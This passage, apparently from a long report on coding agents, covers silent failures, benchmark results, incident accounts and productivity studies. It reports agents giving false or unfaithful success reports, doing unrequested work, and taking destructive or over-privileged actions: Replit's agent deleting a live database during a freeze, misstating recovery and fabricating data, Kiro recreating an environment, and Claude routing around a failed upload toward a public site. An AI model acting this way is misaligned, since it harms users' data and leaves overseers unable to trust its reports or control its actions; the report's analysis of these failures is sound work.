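| Claude Fable 5.1 | 51% | 38% |
| Grok 4.7 | 86% | 82% |
| All nine models | 65% | 57% |

Clean reports from Opus 5.5 were somewhat useful, though about one in four was wrong, while those from Grok 4.7 were almost useless.

Ordinary tasks should fail much less often than this. Each step was a large piece of work, and a single failed check was enough to fail it. Some steps also required the agent to speed up code more than a reference solution did, so a few of the "false" reports must have described code that worked but wasn't fast enough. The benchmark is better evidence of how unreliable a confident final message can be than of how often an agent will fail at a task like fixing a sales report.

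**Weak tests** are one reason for the confidence. Agents in the benchmark typically stopped once the available tests passed. In one project, Claude Fable 5.1 built a program that lays out web pages. The program passed all the public tests but got the size of certain elements wrong. Only two public tests covered those elements, compared with 22 hidden tests.

Tests that the agent writes also repeat any mistake in its understanding of the task. Qwen 3.8 Max, working on an email server, reversed the order of two items in a command to match a test it had written, although the official standard in its files required the original order. In successful attempts, the agent usually checked its work against something independent. In one run, Claude Opus 5.5 found and built the official test suite for a security protocol, then fixed the bugs it exposed.

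A test can also pass because it doesn't run the code that matters. Programmers often replace part of a program with a stand-in called a mock, such as a fake card service that lets them test a checkout without charging anyone. Mocks make tests fast and repeatable, but a pass means little if the mock behaves differently from the real part. If a test of the shop's subscriptions replaced `month_end` with a mock that always returned 31 March, it would still pass after the agent's edit moved the real charge to 1 April.

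Agents use mocks more than people do. Hora and Robbes (2026), in *Are Coding Agents Generating Over-Mocked Tests?*, examined more than 1.2 million commits from 2025 in 2,168 projects. Among commits that touched tests, 36% of the agents' commits added mocks, compared with 26% of the others. Agents also touched tests more often, in 23% of all their commits compared with 13% of all other commits.

Hora and Robbes counted mocks, not missed bugs, and many mocks are sensible, so these figures don't show how many tests prove too little. They also identified agents by the names recorded on each commit, so the comparison group probably included some unlabelled AI-written code. But the result is a good reason to look at what an agent's tests run before taking "all tests pass" as evidence that its code works.

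Security problems can easily get past tests, because a missing protection doesn't stop the software from working. *When Passing Tests Hides Vulnerabilities* (2026) sorted 170 confirmed silent security failures by agents. In the largest group, the agent left out a protection that the task called for. In others, the agent added a defence that an attacker could get around, or introduced the weakness itself. The study classified only known failures, so it doesn't show how often agents produce them.

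**Misread requests** made up 27% of the failures in the session logs. Typically the agent chose a reasonable meaning that wasn't the developer's. In 44% of these cases, the request had left out something important. One developer asked for pagination, meaning numbered pages, and got a page that kept loading more items as the user scrolled. That mistake is easy to spot in a browser, but a misreading of how the shop calculates refunds might go unnoticed until a customer complained.

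Running the agent again may not reveal a misreading. In *Confident and Wrong* (2026), models attempted the same tasks repeatedly, and a model's wrong solutions to a task were usually nearly identical, so agreement between attempts did not show that the model was right. Different models also tended to fail silently on the same tasks. Seven tasks misled at least three of the four models, although another 16 misled only one. An automated reviewer based on a different model might catch some of those 16 misreadings but could well repeat the other seven. The models included GPT-5 and Llama 4, which are now old, and newer ones may misread different tasks.

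**Work beyond the request** is also hard to notice, because the part the engineer asked for may be fine. In one of Zeng and colleagues' projects, GPT-6 Astra upgraded a Java library that nobody had asked it to touch, and the web application began sending two kinds of request to the wrong place. In another run, the agent made the same upgrade, compared the application's behaviour with the original, noticed the difference and undid the upgrade.

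In 10.2% of the failures in the session logs, the agent did more than the developer had asked. Some agents treated a question about the code as permission to change it. The most common failure, breaking an explicit instruction, can be just as hard to notice. One developer asked for a small database change to let a single column stay empty, and the agent turned it into a full migration procedure. The developer noticed, but checking only whether the column now accepted empty values would not have revealed the problem.

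**False reports of success** accounted for 22.6% of the logged failures. Agents claimed that uploads, tests or deployments had worked, and the developer's next message showed that they hadn't. Developers presumably caught these because they tried the result soon afterwards, and nobody knows how many other false claims they believed.

*Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents* (2026) points out that an agent may complete a task but misdescribe what it observed, what its files contain or why the solution works. An engineer who bases her next decision on that description may introduce a fault herself.

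### When something blocks the agent

When an agent can't do what people asked, it often tries another way, though they might expect it to stop. Claude Code does this after a block in auto mode. The payroll company Gusto says about 10% of its auto mode sessions since mid-May 2026 included at least one block.

Anthropic describes three actions that auto mode stopped inside the company. In one, Claude tried to upload a report to an internal drive. When that failed, it tried to publish the report on a public code-sharing site. The classifier blocked this and prompted the person to decide what to do next. Without the block, Claude could truthfully have told the person that it had shared the report, and nothing in the message would have indicated a leak.

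In the second case, Claude tried to kill processes across about 2,000 pods (small units that run software on a cluster of computers). It had also prepared deletions that would have ended training jobs on hundreds of AI chips. In the third, someone asked for read-only access to billing information, and Claude chose a role with full administrative control of the account. That role would also have let the person read the bills, so they might never have noticed the extra permissions.

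Only the failed upload clearly shows an agent working around an obstacle, while the other two examples show actions far larger than the task needed. Anthropic says Claude found a safer way or checked with the user each time, but the company picked these examples to promote auto mode and doesn't list comparable actions that the classifier missed.

### Replit's deleted database

In July 2025, a coding agent from the software company Replit deleted a live database while Jason Lemkin, the founder of a community for software businesses, was trying it out. The database held records on more than 1,200 executives and 1,190 companies. Fortune (2025) reported that Lemkin had declared a freeze, which meant the agent was not supposed to change anything.

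When Lemkin questioned the agent, it replied that it had run commands without permission and ignored his instructions. It also told him, wrongly, that he couldn't restore the data by rolling the database back. Lemkin recovered the data himself and later said he should have challenged the claim. OECD's *Replit AI Coding Tool Deletes Live Production Database and Fakes Data* (2025) adds that the agent made up data to cover the error. The OECD summary, which is AI-generated, also describes the data loss as permanent, although Lemkin recovered the data.

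The deletion was obvious, but the false advice about recovery was a second failure with no visible sign. If Lemkin had believed the advice, he might have lost data that was still recoverable.

Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, called the deletion "unacceptable". He said the company had begun automatically separating development databases from live ones, was improving its rollback system, and was working on a mode in which the agent could plan without changing anything. The separation is probably the most useful change for someone who isn't watching the agent, because it doesn't depend on the agent obeying an instruction.

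### Amazon's outages

Amazon disputes much of what newspapers have reported about its AI tools. In December 2025, a service that customers of its cloud business, AWS, use to track their spending went down in one region for 13 hours. Four people told the Financial Times that engineers had let Amazon's coding agent Kiro make changes, and that it chose to "delete and recreate the environment", according to The Decoder. TechRadar's *Recent AWS issues blamed on AI tools* quotes a source saying the engineers let the agent work "without intervention".

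Amazon blamed "user error" and said that a role with the wrong access settings could have caused the same problem with any tool, or with none. It received no customer inquiries about the interruption. Engadget's *13-hour AWS outage reportedly caused by Amazon's own AI tools* reports the company's reply that the engineer had "broader permissions than expected". Amazon's account and the newspaper's can both be true, because loose permissions made the deletion possible and, if the newspaper's sources are right, the agent decided to use them. Amazon then made peer review mandatory for access to live systems. It denies that a second AWS incident, which employees described to the newspaper, happened.

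In March 2026, four serious incidents hit Amazon's shopping site within a week, and one kept customers from checking out for six hours. *Amazon puts humans further back in the loop* (Roytburg, 2026) explains that the Financial Times saw two versions of an internal document about the problems. Only the earlier version listed "GenAI-assisted changes" as a factor in a series of incidents going back months.

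Amazon says only one of the incidents involved an AI tool, and none involved code written by AI. In that one case, an engineer followed bad advice that the tool had drawn from an outdated internal wiki. So even by Amazon's account, the person between the AI and the live system didn't notice that the advice was wrong. The company also says its own systems let the mistake spread further than it should have.

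Amazon updated its internal guidance afterwards. It also began a 90-day "code safety reset" on 335 critical systems, requiring engineers to get two reviews and document their changes, according to a Business Insider report relayed by NDTV. Amazon denied introducing new approval rules for AI-assisted work. The two accounts don't necessarily conflict, because the reported reset applies to changes to particular systems, whether or not anyone used AI to make them.

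### Incidents in autumn 2026

In September 2026, a developer wrote that Claude Code had deleted 48,218 files from a live project in 103 seconds. TechRadar's *‘Do not let programs run commands on your machine’* bases the story on a Reddit post that has since disappeared. SC Media UK's *AI coding agent deletes 48,000 files due to mishandled Windows junctions* attributes the loss to folders that are really links to other folders, so deleting their contents can delete files elsewhere. If the account is accurate, even an engineer watching the agent would have had less than two minutes to understand what was happening and press Esc.

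The following month, Tom's Hardware's *Unsupervised AI agent reportedly deletes TV show’s entire edit weeks before release* reported that an unsupervised agent with access to a production server had wiped the show's finished season. As with Replit, the loss was easy to notice, but by then no one could prevent it.

AI also contributed to a wave of outages in November, though apparently not through coding agents running unsupervised. AI models have been finding security flaws so quickly that technical teams are rushing to fix them. Forlini (2026) reports in *'A failure of implementation'* that a spokesperson for US Senator Mark Warner linked badly implemented fixes to failures at several banks and in an internal system at the National Security Agency. Amit Shah, who runs an AI company, told Forlini that the person approving a fix "sees a recommendation, not the systems it touches".

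*AI code causes real world production outages* (Stokel-Walker, 2026) reports a survey of 300 senior engineering leaders, 81% of whom said they had experienced a production incident or outage linked to AI coding tools within six months. Respondents also estimated that 35% of AI-generated code reached users before their teams fully understood it. The survey came from Undo, which sells debugging tools, and covered large companies with complex software, where incidents are common anyway. Respondents decided for themselves what counted as "linked" to AI. The 81% is a share of companies, so it doesn't show how often a given change causes an outage.

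### Fewer failures, but the same number of silent ones

A better model will usually fail less often, but that doesn't guarantee fewer silent failures. The numbers in this example are invented:

| Out of 100 tasks | Older model | Better model |
|---|---|---|
| Failures that show themselves | 7 | 1 |
| Silent failures | 3 | 3 |
| All failures | 10 | 4 |

With the better model, total failures fall by 60%, from ten to four, but three failures are silent with either model. An engineer who waits for signs of trouble sees a larger drop, from seven problems to one. Yet the error rate in work that looks finished hardly changes, going from 3 tasks in 93 with the older model to 3 in 99 with the better one.

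The improvement may even make things worse if she checks less because of it. Suppose she previously read every finished change and caught two of the three silent failures, so one reached customers. The better model still produces three, but she now reads only half the changes and catches one, so two reach customers.

*How Coding Agents Fail Their Users* offers some evidence of a shift in this direction. It found that failures per developer message became less common between February 2025 and April 2026. Among the remaining failures, the shares involving faulty code and wrong diagnoses fell, while the shares involving violated instructions and inaccurate reports rose. Because the overall failure rate fell, the larger share of inaccurate reports doesn't mean that they became more frequent. The data also leaves out those that nobody caught.

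Zeng and colleagues' results suggest that silent failures can become less common too. Claude Opus 5.5 failed 43% of steps but named gaps in 68% of those failures, so at most 14% of all its steps were silent failures. Across all nine models, the figure was about 34%. Better performance doesn't fully explain the difference. Apart from the two Claude models, no model named gaps in more than 37% of its failures, even though some performed fairly well. How a developer trains a model to report on its work may matter as much as how well the model codes.

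### Whether agents know when to stop

The nine models reported success without reservations after 73% of the steps they passed and 52% of those they failed. Such a report is therefore some evidence that a step passed, but too weak for an engineer to rely on alone.

The agents also stopped early. For six of the nine models, the median failed step used about a quarter to a third of the available time, leaving well over an hour. Zeng and colleagues conclude that the agents' own judgement that the work was complete, rather than the time available, limited what they achieved.

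Many failed sessions contained evidence of the fault before the agent stopped. DeepSeek V4.1 Flash's program returned an invalid value where the documentation called for zero. The agent accepted the result because the earlier version did the same, and stopped with more than three hours left. Claude Fable 5.1 ran a checking tool that flagged 11 parts of its code, then judged those parts acceptable. An engineer following either session might have questioned the decision, but the agent's final message could easily omit it.

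An agent's written reasoning can help a supervisor if she reads it and it reflects how the agent reached its decision. She is unlikely to read hours of it for several agents at once, though another AI model could search it for warnings the agent dismissed. In December 2026, the UK AI Security Institute reported in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* that frontier models are becoming harder to oversee through their written reasoning.

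A record of what the agent did is less likely to be wrong than its explanation of why it did it. In *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents*, Hasan and Biswas recommend tying an agent's status reports to the commands it ran, the diff and checks of the system's actual state. For the shop, such a report would link "all tests pass" to the test results, list the shared date file among the changes and show the command that rebuilt the stored reports. The engineer would learn about the damage to the accountant's corrections that afternoon. She would still have to think of subscriptions herself, because the agent never connected them with the sales report.

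## How much faster engineers finish their work

Engineers who let an agent run give up some chances to catch its mistakes, mainly because they hope to get more done. The cleanest way to measure how much time AI saves is a randomised trial, in which chance decides whether a developer may use AI for each task. METR (2026) describes two such trials with experienced open-source developers. AI slowed the developers down in the earlier trial, and METR doesn't trust the results of the later one.

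### METR's two trials

The first trial ran from February to June 2025 with 16 developers. They chose 246 tasks from their to-do lists, splitting large jobs into pieces of an hour or two, and estimated how long each would take with and without AI. Tasks took 19% longer with AI. The confidence interval, a range of effects that fit the data reasonably well, ran from 2% to 39% longer. The developers still believed AI had cut their time by about 20%.

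This result is now mostly of historical interest because agents have improved so much. It is also weak evidence about letting agents work on their own, since most developers in the experiment, by Becker and colleagues, said they read every line.

The second trial began in August 2025 with ten of the original developers and 47 new ones, some of whom worked on smaller and newer projects. Together they submitted more than 800 tasks. The returning developers took 18% less time with AI (with an interval from 38% less to 9% more), which makes them about 1.2 times as fast. The new developers took 4% less time (with an interval from 15% less to 9% more).

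Both intervals include zero effect, so the numbers alone aren't enough to show that AI saved either group time. METR still thinks AI probably helped developers more in early 2026 than a year earlier, partly because of its interviews with participants. But it calls its data "only very weak evidence" for the size of the increase.

### Why the second trial probably understates the savings

Developers in the trial had to do about half their tasks without AI, and by late 2025 many didn't want to. One compared working without AI to crossing a city on foot after getting used to Uber. Some refused to take part. Among those who did, 30% to 50% said they had left some tasks out of the trial because they didn't want to do them without AI. One avoided tasks that AI could finish in two hours but that would take 20 hours by hand.

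Suppose a developer has eight tasks that take two hours each with or without AI, and two that take 20 hours each by hand but two hours each with AI. AI would cut the total from 56 hours to 20. If the developer submits only the first eight tasks, the trial will measure no time savings.

METR concludes that the missing developers and tasks make its estimates too low. It lists several other problems without always saying which way they push the result, but the likely direction is often clear from how the trial worked:

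| Problem | Likely effect on the measured time saving |
|---|---|
| Keen AI users refused to take part | Too small |
| Developers kept back tasks they wanted AI for | Too small |
| METR cut the pay from $150 to $50 an hour | Too small, because more people refused or kept tasks back |
| Developers abandoned some tasks when they couldn't use AI | Too small, if these were the slowest tasks |
| Developers worked on something else while an agent ran | Too small if they counted the waiting time, too large if they left out time spent checking |
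| The finished work differed in quality | Too small if they did more thorough work with AI, too large if they did worse work |

Running agents in the background makes "time spent" hard to define. Suppose the shop's engineer assigns the sales report to an agent at ten o'clock, works on the refund page until 10:50, and then checks the report for ten minutes. The report took an hour, but perhaps only 15 minutes of her attention. If she records an hour, the agent looks slow, even though she also finished much of another task.

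Some engineers accept a slow agent because they can do other work while it runs. *Adoption and Impact of Command-Line AI Coding Agents* (Murphy-Hill, Butler and Savelieva, 2026) quotes a senior Microsoft engineer whose tasks often needed five to ten clarifying prompts and several more about errors, with each prompt taking 10 to 15 minutes. The engineer still found the agent useful, because "now I can just prompt it and switch to another task". Timing only the task given to the agent might show no saving.

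METR points out that only a minority of developers and tasks seem to be missing, which limits the error. In *Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment*, the blogger TFD (2026) estimated how large the error might be. TFD found a speedup of 6% across the whole sample, 12% on tasks that developers had expected AI to shorten by at least an hour, and about 25% for the developer who gained most. When TFD assumed that half the sample was missing and would have shown speedups similar to these larger ones, the overall speedup rose to 20%.

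TFD chose its assumptions to favour a large speedup, but the actual speedup could still exceed 20%. The calculation can only use gains that appeared in the trial, and the developers may not have submitted the kind of task that falls from 20 hours to two.

### Estimates from transcripts and surveys

Researchers can avoid these problems by studying work that people did with AI anyway, but then they have to guess how long it would have taken without AI. METR had an AI model estimate this for 5,305 Claude Code transcripts that seven of its technical staff produced in January 2026, then divided the model's estimate by the time each person had spent. By this measure, the seven were between about 1.5 and 13 times as fast with Claude Code.

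METR calls these figures a soft upper bound. In most of the 34 cases it checked, the model's estimate of the time without AI was longer than a person's. The model's estimates were also for a generic experienced engineer, but the staff were often specialists who would have worked faster. Some of the work wouldn't have happened without AI. In a sample of eight pull requests from one person, such work made up about 47% of the estimated hours.

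The transcripts also leave out the rest of the working day. In METR's example, someone who codes at four times the normal speed for four hours and then spends four hours in meetings gets 2.5 times as much done overall.

METR's method is also weak for comparing styles of supervision, because it measured a person's time by counting the ten-minute periods in which they typed at least one message. An engineer who reads a diff for half an hour without typing may add nothing to the total, so someone who reads every line could look about as fast as someone who reads none.

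The method includes the time saved by running agents in parallel, because it counts each ten-minute period once, however many sessions are active. The person with the largest time saving ran at least 2.3 main agents at once on average, while the others averaged between 1.05 and 1.52. METR suspects that running several agents helped, and that its trials may have missed this gain because developers did their tasks one at a time. But with only seven people, the difference could easily come from their jobs or habits. The extra agents may also have done less important work.

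People's estimates of how much AI speeds them up are mostly much higher than the speedups measured in the trials. METR surveyed 349 technical workers between February and April 2026, and the median respondent thought AI made them three times as fast. Respondents gave lower estimates of how much AI increased the value of their work, with medians from 1.4 to 2 times, depending on the question.

Only about 2% of the people METR emailed replied, and those with strong views on AI may have been more willing to complete a long questionnaire. METR looked closely at seven respondents who reported at least a tenfold gain in value on two or more questions. It could see the finished work of two of them, and is confident that both overstated the gain. METR's own staff gave the lowest value estimates of any group, perhaps because they knew how wrong developers had been in the first trial.

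The developers in the first trial thought they had taken about 80% of their usual time but actually took 119%, so they overstated their speed by a factor of about 1.5. If the survey's respondents made the same proportional error, their reported threefold speedup would really be about twofold. This correction is rough, because nobody knows whether people misjudge today's agents by the same amount, and most of the respondents weren't software engineers.

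Anthropic got an even higher figure when it polled 130 of its research staff in March 2026. The median respondent thought they produced about four times as much with Claude Mythos Preview as they would have without AI, compared with the 50% gain staff reported in 2025. Anthropic asked about the kinds of projects they would have worked on anyway, which should exclude some of the extra tasks that inflate METR's transcript figures. It still expects the true gain to be somewhat lower, because many respondents may not have thought carefully about the question.

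It is also unclear what "four times as much" means for a company. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* considers a literal reading, in which AI helps Anthropic as much as if every technical employee did four hours' work in each hour. If engineers write code four times as fast but their colleagues take as long as before to decide what to build or to check the result, the company may gain much less than that.

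### Counting pull requests

Company records don't depend on anyone's memory, but they usually measure output rather than how long tasks take. An engineer who merges 30% more pull requests may be working faster, working longer or splitting the same work into smaller pieces.

Suproteem Sarkar of the University of Chicago studied what happened after Cursor made its agent the default. *The productivity impact of coding agents*, Schulz's summary of the results for Cursor, reports that companies already using Cursor merged 39% more pull requests, relative to the trend at companies that didn't use it during the study. The average size of a pull request hardly changed, so engineers probably weren't just splitting the same work into more pull requests. But companies that choose an AI code editor early may differ from the rest in other ways, such as how fast they are growing.

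Murphy-Hill and colleagues studied engineers at Microsoft who were using Claude Code or GitHub's Copilot CLI in the first full week of January 2026. They used the output of engineers who never tried either tool to predict how much the adopters would have merged without the tools. Over almost four months, the adopters merged 24% more than predicted, with an interval from 14.5% to 33.7%. As a check, the researchers repeated the calculation as if the tools had arrived in October 2025 and found no gain.

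The increase was still about 20% in March and April, whereas an earlier gain from Cursor in open-source projects had faded within a few months. Microsoft's engineers already had Copilot in their code editors, including an agent, so the 24% is what the command-line agents added on top of existing AI tools. All three researchers work for Microsoft, which sells AI tools and owns GitHub.

*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) followed 802 developers at an unnamed software company for 28 months. In June 2025, the company's chief technology officer asked engineers to double their merged pull requests within a year. By April 2026, the average active developer was submitting 44.3 pull requests a month, 2.09 times as many as in early 2025.

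To estimate how much of this came from AI, He and colleagues compared the change in each developer's output after they started using AI with the change in their coworkers' output over the same months. Output rose by about 12% when a developer started using AI and was higher among those who had used it more. At April 2026 usage levels, it was about 1.5 times the earlier level. The rest of the growth occurred among all developers at the same time. Better models or AI reviewers may have caused some of it, so He and colleagues estimate that AI multiplied output by between 1.5 and 2.09 in total.

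The median pull request grew from 35 to 61 lines, so developers weren't just splitting their work into smaller pieces. Extra working days explain at most a fifth of the gain. The size of the gain is less certain. Two other statistical methods, which compare adopters only with people who hadn't yet adopted AI, put the average increase at about 14% and 18%, but neither result was statistically significant. He and colleagues argue that these methods understate a gain that grows with use.

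The gain also varied widely between people and projects. The quarter of developers who used AI the most roughly tripled their output, while light users gained nothing, though this may be because productive people use AI more. Output rose by 44% in repositories created since 2022 but by only 12% in older ones, and the 12% rise could be due to chance. This difference may help explain why AI slowed down the developers in METR's first trial, who mostly worked on large, established projects.

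The company paid for unlimited use of AI tools and pushed people to use them, so most companies would probably see a smaller gain. Together, the records suggest that coding agents have raised output by roughly 25% to 50% at companies that use them heavily. That is more than METR found in its second trial, but far less than engineers' own estimates.

### Better models or less supervision

None of these studies shows how much of the gain comes from supervising agents less. Models improved during the same months that engineers began letting agents run with less supervision, so either change could have raised output. For example, the developers who returned for METR's second trial had better agents than in the first, more practice with them, and probably different habits for checking the agents' work.

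The most direct figure comes from Anthropic, which said in August 2026 that auto mode users on its Team and Enterprise plans ship about 25% more pull requests. It published the figure when it announced auto mode as the new default, and gave no method or comparison group. If it compared them with people who hadn't switched, the auto mode users may already have been more productive, since experienced users tend to approve less by hand. If it compared them with their own earlier output, newer models may account for some of the increase.

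Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026), in *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, used data on more than 100,000 GitHub developers to study two ways of working with agents. Developers either watch the agent and approve its changes as it works, or hand over a task and get back a pull request. About half a year after adoption, supervised agents had raised developers' commits by 109%, and agents working alone had added commits equal to another 34% of the developers' earlier output.

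This doesn't mean that close supervision brings three times the benefit, because the developers chose which tasks to hand over completely and may have handed over only a few. The study also counts commits rather than hours, and a developer who spends a minute assigning a task and ten minutes checking the result may save more time per commit than one who watches an agent all afternoon. Tools such as Claude Code can be used either way, so some of the work counted as supervised may have had very little supervision.

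Heavy workloads may also explain part of the increase, because people tend to try new tools when they are busy. To check for this, Demirer and colleagues studied developers who adopted Docker, a software-packaging tool that doesn't use AI. Those developers' commits rose by 23% in the long run. Docker itself may have caused some of that rise, but even if heavy workloads caused all of it, they would not account for most of the 109% increase.

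Demirer and colleagues attribute much of the growth in the gain to better models. Among developers who took up Claude Code within three weeks of its release, the gain fell at first, levelled off, and then rose sharply after Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.5 in November 2025. A sudden rise is easier to explain by a new model than by gradual learning. But engineers may also have started to check the new model less because they found it made fewer mistakes, in which case some of the extra output would come from the change in supervision.

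He and colleagues found no clear extra gain for AI users after the release of Opus 4.5 or two other models. The two findings are compatible, because the study compared AI users with coworkers who weren't using AI in the same month, which hides any benefit that reached both groups. The comparison was also limited because only 36 developers in the sample were still working without AI after the last release.

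After June 2025, an AI reviewer checked 82% of the company's pull requests, whether or not the author had used AI that month, and people reviewed a smaller share. Because this large change in supervision affected everyone at about the same time, the 1.5-fold estimate also leaves out any time the company saved or lost as a result.

### A trial of supervision itself

To separate the two causes, researchers could give every engineer an agent and then randomise both the model and the style of supervision. The hours in this example are invented, and show how much of an engineer's time each task takes:

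| | Engineer reads every line | Engineer steps in when needed |
|---|---|---|
| Older model | 4 hours | 3 hours |
| Newer model | 3 hours | 1.5 hours |

An engineer who went from reading every line of the older model's code to stepping in only when the newer one needed help would save 2.5 hours. The better model alone would save one hour, as would less supervision alone. Combining them would save another half hour, because letting an agent run saves more time when it makes fewer mistakes. Existing studies mostly observe people moving from the top left of the table to the bottom right, so they can't show how much of the saving comes from the better model, less supervision, or the combination.

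A trial like this would largely avoid METR's worst problem, because nobody would have to work without AI. Some engineers might still refuse to read every line, or agree to but then skim. Researchers would therefore need to compare engineers by the style they were randomly assigned, and separately measure how closely they followed it. They should also test approving actions separately from reading code.

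A study could have each engineer use one supervision style for a week and then switch. METR randomised single tasks, which works badly when someone has three agents running at once. Over a week, researchers could add up everything the engineer finished and all the hours they worked, without having to decide which task each minute belonged to. Engineers would list their planned tasks before learning which style they would use, and the researchers would count abandoned tasks as well as finished ones.

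The measurement would also have to include time spent on the code after the merge. If the shop's engineer accepts the sales report without reading the change to `month_end`, she might save 20 minutes that day and then lose an afternoon in April correcting subscription charges. *(Im)Paired Programming* (2026) gives another reason to include later work. In its user study, people who had an agent write their code did better on the first task than people who wrote it themselves with a chatbot's help, but no better when they had to extend the code without the agent.

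The trial would have to be large. METR's confidence interval for new developers was 24 percentage points wide, and halving that would take roughly four times as much data. Dividing people among several models and supervision styles would require even more.

A company that sells coding agents could run a simpler version at much lower cost. When Anthropic made auto mode the default, for example, it could have switched a random half of its customers' teams a few months before the others. Both halves would have had the same models, and Anthropic could have compared their output, their hours and the faults they later had to fix. That would measure the effect of engineers no longer approving each action, but it wouldn't show what happens when they also stop reading the code.

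## How much the extra code is worth

### Eight times as much code

In June 2026, Anthropic reported that its typical engineer was merging eight times as much code per day as in 2024. Claude had written more than 80% of the merged code. Anthropic calls the eightfold figure "almost certainly an overstatement of the true productivity gain" because it measures the quantity of code, not the quality. The company says it doesn't reward people for writing more lines, so they had no direct reason to pad their code.

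The figure may also not describe a "typical" contributor. Thomas Kwa, a researcher at METR, points out that it is total code divided by the number of contributors. A small group of very heavy agent users could therefore account for much of the rise.

Other organisations also have trouble putting a value on the extra code. *How Do Practitioners Build SE Agents?* (2026) describes one where AI-generated code grew from about four million lines a year to a projected 15 million a month, 45 times the earlier rate. Someone who worked there said, "I also don't know what the delta is worth."

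The research group Epoch AI measured the output of 41 core contributors to OpenAI's public Codex repository in hours of work instead of lines of code. Three AI models read each merged pull request and estimated how long an experienced engineer who knew the code would need to make the same change without AI. Epoch took the middle estimate and divided the hours evenly among the days when the contributor committed code for that change. In the second quarter of 2026, 8% of contributors' working days had at least 24 hours of estimated work, up from 2% a year earlier.

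The 2% is only two days out of 101, because the repository had just opened. The share was about 1% in the second half of 2025, so nearly all the growth came in 2026. Even in the latest quarter, three-quarters of days had less than 12 hours of estimated work. The estimates are also rough: on the median pull request, the highest of the three estimates was 2.5 times the lowest. If the middle estimate were too high by that factor, a day estimated at 24 hours of work would really have less than ten.

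Epoch treats its result as an upper bound on the time saved, even if the estimates are accurate. Without AI, the contributors would have built less, or something simpler, rather than spend 24 hours making the same changes by hand.

### Three measures of the gain

METR separates three kinds of uplift that people often confuse:

- **Uplift on old tasks** is how many times longer the work of a typical day before AI would take without AI than with it.
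- **Uplift on new tasks** is the same ratio for the work people choose to do now that they have AI.
- **Uplift in value** is how many times as much value people produce in the same working time, once they have rearranged their work around AI.

In METR's example, an engineer works eight hours a day and takes an hour to write a document or a pull request. Before AI, she writes four of each a day. AI halves the time for a pull request but doesn't help with documents. She still spends half her day on each, so she now produces four documents and eight pull requests.

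With AI, her old day's work would take six hours instead of eight, so uplift on old tasks is 8/6, or +33%. Without AI, her new day's work would take 12 hours instead of eight, so uplift on new tasks is 12/8, or +50%. METR assumes a simple formula for value, the square root of the product of documents and pull requests, so extra pull requests are worth less and less if she doesn't also write more documents. The value of her day's work rises from √(4 × 4) = 4 to √(4 × 8) ≈ 5.66, or +41%.

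Uplift in value falls between the other two because she can choose her mix of tasks. With AI, she could have kept her old mix and done a third more of everything, which would be worth 5.33. She chose the new mix instead, so it must be worth at least that much, a rise of at least 33%. Before AI, she could have done two-thirds of the new mix in eight hours, which would have been worth about 3.77. She chose four of each instead, worth 4, so her old day was worth at least two-thirds of her new one, and value can't have risen by more than 50%.

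The range is much wider when AI helps more. Suppose a pull request used to take five hours and now takes one, while a document still takes an hour. If an engineer keeps splitting an eight-hour day equally between the two, she goes from four documents and four-fifths of a pull request a day to four of each.

| | Pull requests twice as fast | Pull requests five times as fast |
|---|---|---|
| Uplift on old tasks | +33% | +67% |
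| Uplift in value | +41% | +124% |
| Uplift on new tasks | +50% | +200% |

As agents get faster, the time they save on today's tasks becomes a worse guide to value. Epoch's analysis and METR's study of Claude Code transcripts both measure time saved on new tasks, so both probably overstate the gain in value. The technical workers METR surveyed also reported smaller gains in value than in speed.

The order depends on people dividing their time sensibly. METR warns that the order can reverse if they misjudge how much AI helps, as the developers in its first trial did, or spend time on things they expect to be useful later.

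### Tasks people do only because they are cheap

When people take on work they would never have done by hand, uplift in value can be far below uplift on the new tasks. In *Formal Uplift*, Cunningham and Whitfill (2026) call such work "Cadillac tasks". One of the two writers began building personal apps with Claude Code once Claude Opus 4.5 could produce a working app from a single request. Each app took minutes instead of the months it would once have taken. But that person had written almost no personal software before, so the apps can't have been worth months of work.

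They may still be worth a lot more than a few minutes. Suppose a stock-checking tool for the shop's staff would take 40 hours to write by hand and takes one hour with an agent. If the engineer had considered the tool and decided against it, she thought it was worth less than 40 hours of her other work. If she builds it now, she thinks it's worth at least one hour. Its value could be anywhere between one and 40 hours, but an estimate of time saved on new tasks counts the full 40.

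In a much larger example, Anthropic reports that Claude made more than 800 fixes in April 2026 that cut one class of errors in the company's API to a thousandth of its earlier level. The engineer in charge estimated that the work would have taken a person four years. Anthropic evidently hadn't considered fixing the errors worth that much of an engineer's time, but customers who no longer run into them may benefit a great deal.

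Quispe and Xu (2026) looked for work that people wouldn't have attempted before in *Agentic Delegation and the Language Frontier of Software Developers*. They followed 5,346 developers on GitHub and compared those who had started using Claude Code with those who started later. Before adopting it, developers averaged 0.9 programming languages a month, counting months with no public activity as zero. In the month they adopted it, that number rose by 2.5. They also started using about 1.2 more new languages than expected, where a language counted as new if it hadn't appeared in their public work since January 2024.

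Much of the increase was temporary. Developers were using 1.2 extra languages one month after adoption and 0.7 after two months, and the effect faded towards zero later in the first year.

Some of the rise comes from how Quispe and Xu date adoption. They use a developer's first commit with Claude, which usually contains code in some language. When they excluded the languages in that commit, developers still worked in 1.6 extra languages in the adoption month. When they instead excluded every commit that named Claude as a co-author, about two-thirds of the original increase remained. So developers seem to have done some of the work in other languages themselves, though the remaining commits may include unlabelled AI code.

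Claude Code may not have caused the change. A developer who decides to write an app in Rust, a language she doesn't know, might install an agent for that reason. The new project would then be why she started using both the agent and the language. Activity was already rising in the month before adoption, which fits this explanation. Quispe and Xu describe their results as associations. Both have ties to GitHub, which sells coding agents.

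Still, the results are what one would expect if agents let people take on projects that used to be too much trouble, but they don't measure what those projects were worth. A developer's first Rust app might have thousands of users, or she might have abandoned it after a week. She is also probably worse at checking an agent's Rust code than its code in a language she knows.

*The AI Era's Lines of Code?* (Agarwal, Lvova and colleagues, 2026) analysed 197 evaluations of coding agents from a survey of technical staff at JetBrains, which makes programming tools. The survey asked whether an agent had enabled work in the past month that the person would otherwise have skipped. The answer was yes in 58% of the evaluations that included one. Of 44 descriptions of such work, only one was of work that would have happened anyway, but more slowly. Other examples included fixing a bug in an unfamiliar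 system and finally trying a problem that would have taken weeks.

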